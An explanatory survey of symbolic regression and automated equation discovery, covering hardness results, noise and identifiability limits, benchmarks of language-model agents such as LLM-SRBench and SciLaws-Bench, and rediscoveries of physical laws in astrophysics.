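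*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) showed that a method that finds the best formula quickly in every case is unlikely to exist. Exponential growth in the number of formulas doesn't prove this by itself, because a clever method might not need to examine most of them. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether given whole numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up to a target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not to 29.

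Suppose a dataset has one row, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 31, and formulas may use only addition. A formula can fit this row exactly only if the inputs can be added, with repeats allowed, to make 31, as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ does. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and with it every problem in the large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible. Allowing fitted constants doesn't make the problem easier, because a second row of zeros forces any added constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reached the same conclusion from a problem about networks.

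The proof has limited consequences for practice because it concerns the worst case. The hard puzzles have many variables and numbers with many digits. If the numbers are small, a program can list every total it can reach up to the target. A scientist with three variables measured to four digits doesn't face this difficulty, and Cranmer's statement that the problem is NP-hard even with few variables goes beyond what this proof shows. Virgolin and Pissis also set no limit on the length of the formula. If the user fixes the variables, operators and maximum length, the number of formulas is fixed too, and the time for an exhaustive search grows only in proportion to the amount of data, though it may still be far too long. The proof does give a good reason to doubt any program that promises to find the best formula quickly for every dataset.

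### When noise makes a wrong formula more plausible

*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* examines whether the true formula would rank first among candidate formulas even if the search were perfect. The argument compares the description lengths of two formulas, the true law and a constant. Suppose N measurements have noise of standard deviation s, and the true law's values have variance V over the measured range. The true law's errors have variance s². The constant also misses the variation in the law's values, so its errors have variance s² + V, and encoding them takes (N/2) log(1 + V/s²) more nats than encoding the true law's errors.

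The true law costs more to write down. Let Δ be the extra cost of its structure and k the number of its fitted constants. On average, it has the shorter description only if

(N/2) log(1 + V/s²) > Δ + ½(k − 1) log N

The table uses 100 measurements, V = 1, k = 1 and a structure that costs 10 nats more than the constant's.

| Noise, s | Extra cost of the constant's errors | Extra cost of the true law's structure | Shorter description |
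|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 10 | True law |
| 1 | 34.7 | 10 | True law |
| 2 | 11.2 | 10 | True law, barely |
| 3 | 5.3 | 10 | Constant |

The constant becomes more probable than the true law at a noise level of about 2.1, and at a noise level of 3 it is over 100 times as probable. Four times as many measurements would roughly double the noise level at which the constant overtakes the true law, so with enough data the true law should be more probable at any finite noise level.

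The real noise threshold can be lower, because other wrong formulas may score better than the true law at noise levels where a constant does not. In one simulation with 100 points, wrong formulas began to score better than the true law on some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and did so on nearly all datasets above 2. Constants and other trivial formulas became common only at about 3.

The paper concludes that no method can learn the true law above the threshold. This conclusion needs qualifying because Δ depends on the prior. A program that happened to favour sines might return a true law containing a sine, but because of its prior rather than the data. Knowledge from outside the data, such as a requirement that units balance, can legitimately raise the threshold by excluding rival laws.

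Good predictions don't show which side of the threshold a program is on. When the noise was very high, the selected formula was usually wrong, but its predictions were about as accurate as possible because almost all the error came from noise. Predictions were furthest from the best possible near the threshold, where the program found the true law only some of the time.

### When different mechanisms give identical observations

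Even noise-free data can leave a law undetermined. A constant or a whole mechanism is identifiable if changing it would alter the result of some available experiment.

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a simulated universe with this problem. Two bodies attract each other through a force similar to gravity, and also repel each other with a force

F = βs₁s₂(1 − cos γr)/r²

where r is their distance, β and γ are constants, and s₁ and s₂ are charges that nobody can observe directly. The charges also affect how the bodies respond to sideways forces, but again only through their product. Bodies with charges of 1 and 1 therefore move exactly like bodies with charges of 2 and 0.5. An observer who sees only one pair can't even tell that charges exist. If β is 0.02 and the product is 1, a law with the constant 0.02 and no charges fits just as well.

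Suppose instead that the observer sees three pairs with the same β but products of 1, 2 and 3, which give strengths of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. No single constant fits all three, so the bodies must differ in some hidden property. The strengths give the ratios of the products, but they still don't separate the two charges in a pair. The observations would be the same if the two charges were swapped, or if every charge were doubled and both β and the corresponding constant for sideways motion were divided by four. Separating the charges takes a different experiment. For example, if bodies 1 and 2 each interacted with the same third body, the ratio of the two repulsive forces at equal distance would be s₁/s₂.

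A team of language-model agents inferred the hidden property in all eight runs with a family of pairs, and in one of eight runs with a single pair. But the agents in the family runs were told that an unobserved property existed, so the result doesn't show that agents would think of it unprompted.

A general test for this problem calculates how much each prediction changes when each constant changes slightly. If some combination of small changes leaves every prediction the same, the experiment usually can't determine those constants separately. Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the test to 62 standard systems of differential equations with clean data on every variable, and 60 passed. The problem may be more common in real experiments, which often measure only some of the variables. The concentration of a swallowed drug in the blood, for instance, depends on the fraction absorbed divided by the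 volume it spreads through. More blood samples after oral doses can't separate the two, but an intravenous dose can, because the fraction absorbed is then 1.

In chemical reaction networks, different mechanisms can produce the same equation. Suppose a molecule copies itself at a rate of 3 and breaks down at a rate of 1. Its concentration follows dx/dt = 3x − x = 2x. A molecule that copies itself at a rate of 2 and never breaks down follows the same equation. Perfect measurements of the concentration would reveal the law of growth but not whether the molecule breaks down.

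Szederkényi, Banga and Alonso (2011), in *Inference of complex biological networks*, found the same ambiguity in published models. One model describes a gene that promotes its own activity, with nine reactions among five substances. Even assuming that the equations were known exactly and every substance could be measured, they found that three different networks of nine reactions produced identical equations, and that no smaller network did. In two of the three, the messenger RNA (the gene's working copy) never broke down. Choosing the network with the fewest reactions, as sparse methods do, therefore can't identify the correct one.

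Biological knowledge can narrow down which reaction networks are possible. In a model of a switch in the yeast cell cycle, 28 reactions were mathematically possible, but the original network had only 18. Ruling out four well-chosen reactions left the original network as the only possibility.

Differential equations can also be ambiguous if the data cover too little of a system's behaviour. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of a soliton, a single wave that keeps its shape as it travels. A soliton may arise from a complicated nonlinear law, but if it moves at a constant speed c, it also obeys the simpler equation ∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a more general result, that a system's equations are usually discoverable only if it is chaotic. A plausible reason is that chaotic systems keep visiting new states,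 while others settle into a small part of their range. The result must concern searches over very broad classes of equations, since five points were enough to recover the logistic law when there were only three candidate terms.

### Many formulas that are almost equally good

Formulas that differ in principle can be nearly impossible to distinguish over the range of the data. Desmond describes a search for a formula giving the universe's expansion rate, H, as a function of redshift, z, which is higher for light from earlier times. The standard law is H² = H₀²[Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³], where H₀ is today's rate and Ω_Λ and Ω_m are the shares of dark energy and matter. On measurements of 1,590 supernovae, 36 formulas had shorter descriptions than this law. The best, H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z), came out 136 times as probable as the standard law.

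If matter's share is one third, the standard law is H²/H₀² = 1 + z + z² + z³/3. The competing law begins 1 + z + z² + z³/2, so the two first differ in the z³ term.

| Redshift | H/H₀, standard law | H/H₀, rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.054 | 1.054 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.339 | 1.355 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1.826 | 2.000 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 3.109 | 5.196 | 67% |

When the fits are this close, the simpler formula ranks first. Desmond gives the same explanation for why H² = θ(1 + z)² ranks first on a smaller dataset of 32 points. But no share of matter can reproduce that formula's expansion, θ(1 + 2z + z²), so the small number of points is probably the more important reason there.

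These searches don't establish which formula is true. *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira, 2023) tests this more directly, using artificial galaxy data with the same range and errors as real measurements. The data came from a known formula that gives the total acceleration of stars and gas from the acceleration that visible matter alone would cause. An exhaustive search ranked 15 formulas above the true one. The top formula differs from the true one by about 4 percent at the lowest acceleration in the data, but by a factor of ten at a ten-thousandth of that acceleration.

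Desmond and colleagues argue that more points of the same kind would not rank the true formula first, and that doing so would require smaller errors or a wider range. This is compatible with the result that enough data can overcome any noise, because that result assumes exact inputs and a correct description of the errors. The galaxy data have errors in both quantities, and Kronberger and colleagues, who include Desmond and Bartlett, later replaced the original treatment of those errors because it can bias the fitted constants. More data doesn't remove such a bias.

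A program could report every formula that scores within a chosen distance of the best, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) computed complete sets for small decision trees, which let users check how much a variable's importance differs between good models and whether the models' predictions agree. Exhaustive search can find the set for formulas up to its size limit. In the supernova example, a reader would learn that the standard law scores only 4.91 nats worse than the best formula, and that measurements at a redshift of 2 would be much more informative than additional ones at 0.1. The reader could also prefer the standard law because it follows from an established theory of gravity.

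However, agreement among the formulas can be misleading outside the range of the data. Desmond calculated, across all the formulas, a probability close to 1 that the total acceleration in galaxies levels off at a constant as the pull of visible matter approaches zero. The probability was also close to 1 for artificial data generated from a law in which the acceleration keeps falling towards zero. The formulas agreed because they shared a bias towards simplicity that the data couldn't correct.

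*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise tends to produce large sets of good models, and that a large set probably contains a simple one. A legible formula that predicts well is then easier to find but less likely to be the true law.

### What better algorithms can and can't change

Search methods could be much improved. Kronberger and colleagues ran a simple genetic program 50 times on each of two scientific datasets, and it never found the best formula of up to 10 or 12 nodes. Only about 10 to 20 percent of the formulas it tried were new. An idealised random search that never repeated a formula reached the same success rate with about a tenth as many, although it used far more computation to fit the constants in each. But the search in the artificial galaxy test was exhaustive, and it still ranked 15 wrong formulas above the right one.

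Overcoming the noise threshold takes more or cleaner measurements, or outside knowledge that excludes rival formulas. Distinguishing formulas that agree over the measured range usually takes a wider range. If two mechanisms give identical results in every experiment of one kind, only a different kind of experiment or outside knowledge can separate them. Algorithms can help by identifying the most useful experiment. *Discriminating between rival biochemical network models* (Mélykúti, August and colleagues, 2010) develops three ways to design experiments that separate models that fit equally well. In the drug example, Shetty and Braga-Neto's program recommended the intravenous dose, which pharmacologists also use.

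## Benchmarks in which the right law is known

Benchmark designers often choose a formula, calculate data from it, give a program only the data, and compare the program's answer with the original formula. This lets them score symbolic recovery, which is impossible for a real dataset whose law is unknown.

Tests of symbolic recovery and predictive accuracy can accept different formulas. Suppose the planted law is Kepler's, T = a^1.5, and three programs return a√a, 1.02a^1.5 and a^1.5 + 0.001a. The first is the same law in another notation. The second has the right form, but its periods are 2 percent too long. The third has an extra term but gives every planet's period to within 0.2 percent. A test that requires errors below 1 percent accepts the first and third formulas, while a test of symbolic recovery accepts the first and second.

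A scorer also has to recognise equivalent formulas. A computer algebra program can subtract or divide the two formulas and check whether the result is a constant. This test is strict, because a slightly wrong constant inside a sine counts as a failure. *LLM-SRBench*, the benchmark for language-model systems, instead removes the constants and uses GPT-4o to judge whether the remaining forms are equivalent. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 94.6 percent of 130 sampled problems, so a gap of a few points between two systems could come from errors in GPT-4o's verdicts.

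### SRBench

The first large common test was SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021. It compared 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems. In 130 of these, the data were generated from a known formula, taken from either the *Feynman Lectures* or a set of textbook dynamical systems. A formula counted as recovered if it differed from the true one by at most an added or multiplied constant.

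Without noise, AI Feynman recovered 53 percent of the planted formulas, about twice as many as any other method. With 1 percent noise, four other methods recovered more than it did. AI Feynman probably did worse because its tests for symmetry and separability need a very accurate neural network, which is hard to train on noisy data.

The other 122 datasets had no known formula, so La Cava and colleagues compared methods by predictive accuracy and included seven standard machine-learning methods. Operon, a genetic programming system, was the most accurate overall, beating even gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong black-box method for tables of data. Four of the top five methods used genetic programming. This result was encouraging, but most of the datasets were small tables, and some of the accurate formulas were far too long for a person to read.

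Aldeia, Zhang and colleagues, including La Cava and Cranmer, later proposed a successor to SRBench in *Call for Action* (2025). They tested nearly twice as many methods as the original and found that none was best on every dataset. They asked the field to maintain SRBench as a living benchmark, with common rules for tuning and computing time and a procedure for retiring problems that are no longer useful.

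### When the model already knows the answer

Textbook equations are a poor test of discovery for a language model that was trained on them. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 the names, units and typical ranges of the variables in the Feynman equations, but no data. GPT-6 wrote the right formula for 76 percent of the equations.

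*LLM-SRBench* uses two kinds of problem to make recall harder. The 111 problems in LSR-Transform are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. For example, Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², might become a problem whose answer is r = √(kq₁q₂/F). The rearranged formulas are about as complex as the originals, and the benchmark excludes any that a language model could write without seeing the data.

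The 128 problems in LSR-Synth add invented terms to familiar ones. In chemistry, for example, the familiar term −kA² describes a reaction whose rate depends on the square of a concentration A. An invented term might be kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which rises and then falls as A increases. GPT-4o generated both kinds of term, a numerical solver checked that the equations had solutions, and two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

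In 2025, the best system solved 31.5 percent of the LSR-Transform problems and 28.1 percent of those in LSR-Synth. The table shows the first figure beside results that 机器之心 reported in October 2026. Its last column is for a version without the scientific background or the meanings of the variables. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent.

| System | Language model | LSR-Transform | Without variable meanings |
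|---|---|---|---|
| Best system in 2025 | GPT-4o-mini or older | 31.5% | – |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 20.72% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% |

The rise from 31.5 to 93.69 percent reflects both better models and better software. Comparing SRHarness with SR-Scientist shows the effect of software more clearly, because both used the same model and SRHarness solved 35 more of the 111 problems. Codex made a larger gain from a stronger model, solving 76 problems instead of 23.

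Rearranging an equation is a fairly weak defence against recall. A model that recognises Coulomb's law from the words "charge" and "distance" can solve it for r with school algebra. Without the variable meanings, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist solved 25 fewer, but some of those losses may be due to missing clues that a scientist would also use. The 72.97 percent is therefore the more convincing figure, because it shows that an agent can find most of these formulas from numbers alone, at least when the data are clean and the formulas are no longer than those in the *Feynman Lectures*.

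Progress on LSR-Synth is harder to judge because the high scores measure prediction rather than recovery of the true equation. Outside the range of the fitted data, SRHarness predicted accurately on 78 percent of the physics problems and 96 percent of the materials science problems. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 92.41 percent overall, close to Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Rates of symbolic recovery can be far lower. SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B found the true equation on only 7 percent of problems of this kind.

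Invented terms stop a model from copying a whole equation, but they don't show that its scientific knowledge was needed. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that adding a language model's suggestions to a conventional search changed the score only slightly, and not always for the better. That result covers particular operator lists and search budgets, so language models may still be useful here. Even so, attributing a high score on LSR-Synth to scientific knowledge requires a control run without the variables' meanings.

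*NewtonBench* (2025) changes the laws themselves. In one of its 324 tasks, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so a model that recalls Newton's law gets the wrong answer. The tasks cover 12 areas of physics, including refraction, radioactive decay and heat conduction, and the agent has to choose its own experiments in a simulator. The best of the 11 language models tested could often discover the altered laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and even small amounts of noise sharply reduced it. Giving the stronger models a code interpreter sometimes made them perform worse, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

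*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that NewtonBench relies mainly on symbolic equivalence for scoring. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which also uses invented universes, scores prediction and mechanism separately, so it can distinguish a law that predicts well despite a wrong mechanism from one that has the right mechanism but predicts badly.

### SciLaws-Bench

SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tests the same scientific problems on real datasets, where the right law is unknown, and with planted laws, which are known but can be unrealistic. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, drawn from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. In 52 of the problems, one formula has to work across several groups, such as different crystals, with a few constants refitted for each group.

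The first setting, SciLaws-Real, uses the original data and has no planted answer. A model proposes a formula, which then has to predict held-back data. These often lie outside the range of the fitted data, or come from a later period or a new group. For most measures of error, the score is

S = 1 − ½ × (error of the new formula / error of the best published formula)

and negative scores count as zero. A formula that ties the best published one scores 50 percent, one with half its error scores 75, and one with twice its error scores nothing. A separate validity score is the share of requirements from the scientific literature that the formula meets, for example that a quantity never becomes negative or that it levels off at high pressure. A formula that hides a lookup table or a mass of extra constants in its code gets zero for validity.

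The second setting, SciLaws-Parallel, uses a hidden law made by altering a published formula. Several AI agents propose changes, such as an extra term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel, and another model picks the simplest and most plausible variant. A simulator calculates results from this law and adds noise modelled on the scatter in the real data. The contestant starts with no data and has to decide what to measure. It scores 50 percent for finding the published form, 75 percent for also finding most of the added terms, and 100 percent for the complete law.

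All 14 models ran in the same simple agent framework, with up to 30 steps per problem and medium reasoning effort where that setting was available. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Fit (50 = best published formula) | Validity | Hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
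| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

On average, GPT-6 roughly tied the best published formulas, though it did much better on some problems and much worse on others. That average is a strong result for at most 30 steps of automated work on problems that specialists still study. GPT-6 advanced more clearly in structure, recovering the complete hidden law in 42 percent of tasks, while GPT-4o-mini never did. It led GPT-5.5 in structure by 14.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.7). Its leads over GPT-5.5 in fit and validity were about one point each and could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

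GPT-5.4-mini rated both validity and structure. In a sample, its structure ratings matched the consensus of five experts exactly in 67 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98.5 percent. The experts disagreed with one another about as much.

#### Good fits that make bad laws

Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same real-data task to see whether the formula that fitted better was also more valid. The two rankings agreed in only 53.6 percent of 9,279 comparisons; 50 percent would mean no relation. A tie in validity counted as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50, and ties must be fairly common when a formula has only a few requirements to meet. But even when one formula's fit was better by at least 40 points, agreement rose only to 66.4 percent.

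One task concerned how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. Capture peaks sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max fit the data best of all the models, scoring 73 percent, but its formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that the data do not contain. The formula met two of five requirements, and its validity score was zero because it also failed the check for hidden constants. A physicist who graphed the formula would probably notice the false peak, but it could not be detected from the error score.

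A valid formula can also predict badly. In another task, the literature's requirements excluded absurd formulas but allowed many wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini had 37 measurements of how electric charge is distributed in the proton, and had to predict results at up to about three times the highest momentum transfer in those data. The six forms it tried fitted the measurements about equally well, but their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. It chose one that behaved sensibly and met every requirement, but still predicted slightly worse than the best published formula. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit on this task, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores.

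Success on real data was also a poor predictor of success in the simulator, and vice versa. For the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on real data with a cubic trend and three seasonal waves. In the simulator, where the hidden trend was exponential, it fitted an exponential but then submitted a quadratic. For the way crystals bend light of different wavelengths, it recovered the simulator's hidden law completely but chose a different, worse formula for the real data.

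#### The memorisation audit

Huang and colleagues tested how many of the published formulas the models could reproduce without data, as they had done with the Feynman equations. Each model was given the names, units and ranges of the variables and wrote a formula five times. A formula counted as reproduced if at least three attempts had the right structure. GPT-6 reproduced 33.9 percent, compared with 76 percent of the Feynman equations. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 44.1 percent. All 14 models reproduced the formulas in 11 tasks, and none reproduced those in 46.

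Recall helped models find the familiar part of each hidden law but not the new part. On average, they recovered the published form in 92 percent of the tasks where every model knew it and 61 percent of those where none did. They recovered the complete law in 12 to 13 percent of tasks, whether or not they knew the published form. For example, all 14 models recovered the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, but none found the terms added to it. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 39 percent of the 46 tasks where no model knew the published form, close to its 42 percent across all tasks. This result is some of the best evidence that a language model can infer a law's structure from data it chose to collect.

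The audit can understate recall because it prompted models for the most commonly cited formula. A model that could recall the right formula but rated another as more standard would fail. With data available, the same model could try several remembered formulas and keep the one that fits. Huang and colleagues partly checked for this by accepting any published formula that fitted nearly perfectly, which raised the recall rate by only half a point.

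On real data, the models beat the best published formula in 36 percent of the tasks where it was unfamiliar to all of them and in 12 percent of those where it was familiar to all of them. Models may search less for alternatives to a familiar formula, or formulas may become famous because they are hard to improve.

#### Choosing among candidates

Models often found a better formula than the one they submitted. Huang and colleagues scored the intermediate formulas from the single-group tasks and compared the best one in each run with the final answer. The gap in fit averaged 14 points for GPT-5.4-mini but 3 to 4 points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several weaker models found formulas about as good as those the leading models found, so much of the difference in final performance came from which formula each model chose to submit.

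They also ran GPT-5.4-mini 20 times on each real-data task and had it pick the best of its own answers. Going from 5 runs to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the formulas it chose improved by less than 2 points on either measure. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the best available score comes from test data that the model couldn't see, and the highest of 20 scores is partly luck. The model's choices among five formulas are harder to excuse, because 60 percent of them were Pareto-dominated, meaning that another of the five was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one.

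### Recovering the mechanism as well as the law

A model could recover every formula in these benchmarks without being able to explain why any of them hold. *MechBench* (2026), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, gives an agent only the outside behaviour of a system and requires it to return both the law that describes that behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. Its 512 problems were made by altering 16 known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science in scientifically meaningful ways.

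The benchmark scores a mechanism automatically by checking an internal quantity that the law alone shouldn't reveal. 机器之心 gives the example of a planet's acceleration towards the Sun, which follows from Newton's theory. The example is imperfect because, for a circular orbit, anyone can calculate the acceleration from the period and distance by geometry. The designers also searched for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and removed any problem for which they found one. Otherwise, the benchmark would mark some answers wrong even though no observation could rule them out, as the previous section explained.

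The table gives results for a core set of 80 problems.

| | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism wrong when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 35.0% | 13.75% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 47.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the recovery of laws and more than tripled the recovery of mechanisms, so models can get better at recovering mechanisms. But it still missed the mechanism behind 25 of the 58 laws it found. On the hardest problems, which had five alterations each, it recovered half of the laws but only 12.5 percent of the complete mechanisms.

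When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law, its recovery of mechanisms rose from 13.75 to 45 percent. 机器之心 stresses that this is still below half, but the size of the rise seems just as important, because it suggests that failing to find the law caused much of the difficulty. Better symbolic regression would then help with mechanisms too, though it would not be enough on its own.

A second benchmark showed a similar shortfall with explanations in words. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks by combining mechanisms from published papers with the conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets. An agent writes a hypothesis about the mechanism. A separate language model, given the hypothesis but no data, then predicts whether a result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes.

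On the harder tasks, hypotheses from GPT-5.6 Sol led to the right prediction 49.3 percent of the time, not far above the low baseline of 39.9 percent for hypotheses from the wrong tasks. A plain-language description of the true mechanism led to the right prediction 82.9 percent of the time. Adding the equations and constants raised this to 97.5 percent, making the description considerably more informative about new conditions. Part of the agents' shortfall arose because Xie and colleagues counted missing or invalid answers as empty hypotheses, and every configuration had some.

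Mechanisms are also difficult for specialised programs to recover. The best method in *SysBio-SR* (2026) scored 0.447 for recovering the reactions in simulated biochemical systems, where 1 would mean finding every true reaction and no false ones.

### What a planted answer can't test

In a planted problem, there is always a compact law, it uses the variables in the dataset, and someone has usually checked that the data are sufficient to find it. An open problem may not meet any of these conditions. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables matter, and adds enzyme chemistry problems where the agent has to find this out. MechBench had to remove ambiguous problems to make scoring fair, but such problems still occur in real research.

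The planted laws may also suit the systems under test. GPT-4o wrote the invented terms in LSR-Synth, and AI agents proposed the hidden laws in SciLaws-Parallel. Screening for plausibility then favours laws that look reasonable to present-day models and experts, although quantum mechanics would probably have failed such a check in 1890. A system with similar training may find the laws that pass easier to guess than a truly strange one.

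*Unsatz* (2026) comes closer to an open problem because it gives no form for the equation. In one experiment, agents that started fresh solved only 4 of 35 simulated worlds, which were related to worlds investigated earlier. Agents that brought a correct program from the earlier world succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Part of a correct mechanism therefore carried over to the next problem, a benefit that the score on the first problem doesn't measure.

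Scientists also value theories for qualities that matching a hidden formula doesn't measure. *EurekaBench* (2026) has 26 tasks based on research problems such as the flow of ice shelves and the power output of fusion reactors. It scores predictions separately from whether the proposed mechanism offers scientific insight or could guide further research. The strongest agents came close to human scientists on prediction but scored much lower on insight. Insight is harder to score objectively than recovery of a planted law, so the size of this gap is less certain than the recovery figures.

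On an open problem, nobody can tell the agent when it has found the right formula. The agent has to choose among its own candidates, which many models in SciLaws-Bench did poorly, and its choice then has to fit later measurements.

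## Results in physics, astrophysics and cosmology

Benchmarks measure how often a program recovers a known formula. There is no comparable success rate for real research, because scientists mostly publish the searches that worked. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) reports that its method sometimes fails to reconstruct even a known force law, but few papers describe a search that found nothing useful. The cases below are selected successes, so they show what equation discovery can do but not how often it works.

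### Rediscovering Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) without giving the program any of their masses. They used 30 years of positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals for training and three more years for validation.

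The first of the method's two stages trains a graph network, a neural network that treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For each of the 465 pairs, the network calculates a force from the bodies' separation and two adjustable numbers, one for each body. It then adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the network and the numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the data, so the numbers end up serving as masses.

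In the second stage, PySR looks for a formula that reproduces the network's forces at 500 sample points. It tested over 100 million candidates, and the one with the highest score was

**F** = −Gm₁m₂**r**/r³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing the arrow by r³ leaves a force that falls with the square of the distance.

The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's simulated orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months, and its masses were wrong by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6 percent, and the orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus and Neptune's small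 moon Nereid. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others, and a better search algorithm would not change this.

The researchers built a lot of physics into the network: acceleration is force divided by mass, two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, forces add up, and only relative positions matter. They also randomly rotated the training data so that the network would learn that no direction is special. They gave PySR the precomputed distance r as an input and limited it to the four arithmetic operators. PySR still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance.

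Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions. In the terms of the first section, people supplied most of the mechanism (bodies with masses that exert forces on one another), and the program found the law of force. The transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which led to nonsensical laws of gravitation, had no such structure built in.

The "real data" were also easier to work with than raw telescope measurements. They came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions by fitting known equations of motion to observations. The positions therefore already obeyed Newton's law, apart from small effects such as relativity, and had little measurement noise.

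### New formulas from simulated universes

The 2020 paper had already used an earlier version of this method on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how dense a halo's surroundings are from the halos nearby. The measure is the overdensity δ, which is 0 where the density is average and 1 where it is twice the average. The data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. The search returned

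δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

where M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of its neighbour j, and the seven Cs are fitted constants. Heavy neighbours count for more, and distant ones for less.

The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand. The hand-designed formula is not a very demanding baseline. It has three fitted constants and adds up all the mass within a fixed distance, so a neighbour just inside the boundary counts as much as one right beside the halo. Part of the result is also nearly true by definition, since overdensity measures how much matter is nearby.

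In a second test, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings, repeated the whole procedure, and got a formula of the same form. On the remaining halos, the formula was less accurate than the network, with an error of 0.081 compared with 0.063. But on the removed halos, which lay outside the range of the training data, the formula's error rose only to 0.089, while the network's more than doubled to 0.142.

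The paper calls the formula a new law for dark matter. "Fitting formula" seems more accurate, because all the halos came from one simulation at one moment in cosmic history. SymTorch's software demonstration, *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, reproduces the paper's method on simulated particles. This supports the method but doesn't test the halo formula.

*Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning* (Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues, 2022) tests its formula much more widely. The formula estimates the masses of galaxy clusters, which cosmologists need because the number of clusters of each mass depends strongly on what the universe contains. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, changes slightly in energy as it passes through the hot gas in a cluster. The strength of this signal, Y, is proportional to the mass of the gas times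 its temperature. In a simple theory of clusters, the gas mass is proportional to the total mass M, and the temperature to M^(2/3). Y is then proportional to M^(5/3), so M is proportional to Y^(3/5).

Real clusters scatter around this relation, and the program's job was to find a correction. Wadekar and colleagues first used a random forest, a method based on many decision trees, to pick out which other properties of a cluster mattered. Symbolic regression then gave

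M ∝ Y^(3/5)(1 − Ac)

where A is a constant and c is the share of the cluster's gas that lies in the inner half of its radius. If two clusters have the same signal, the formula assigns a lower mass to the one with more of its gas near the centre. This reduced the scatter in the estimated masses of large clusters by 20 to 30 percent. The correction is also easy to interpret. The cores of clusters vary more than their outskirts do, so a cluster's core is a less reliable guide to its mass.

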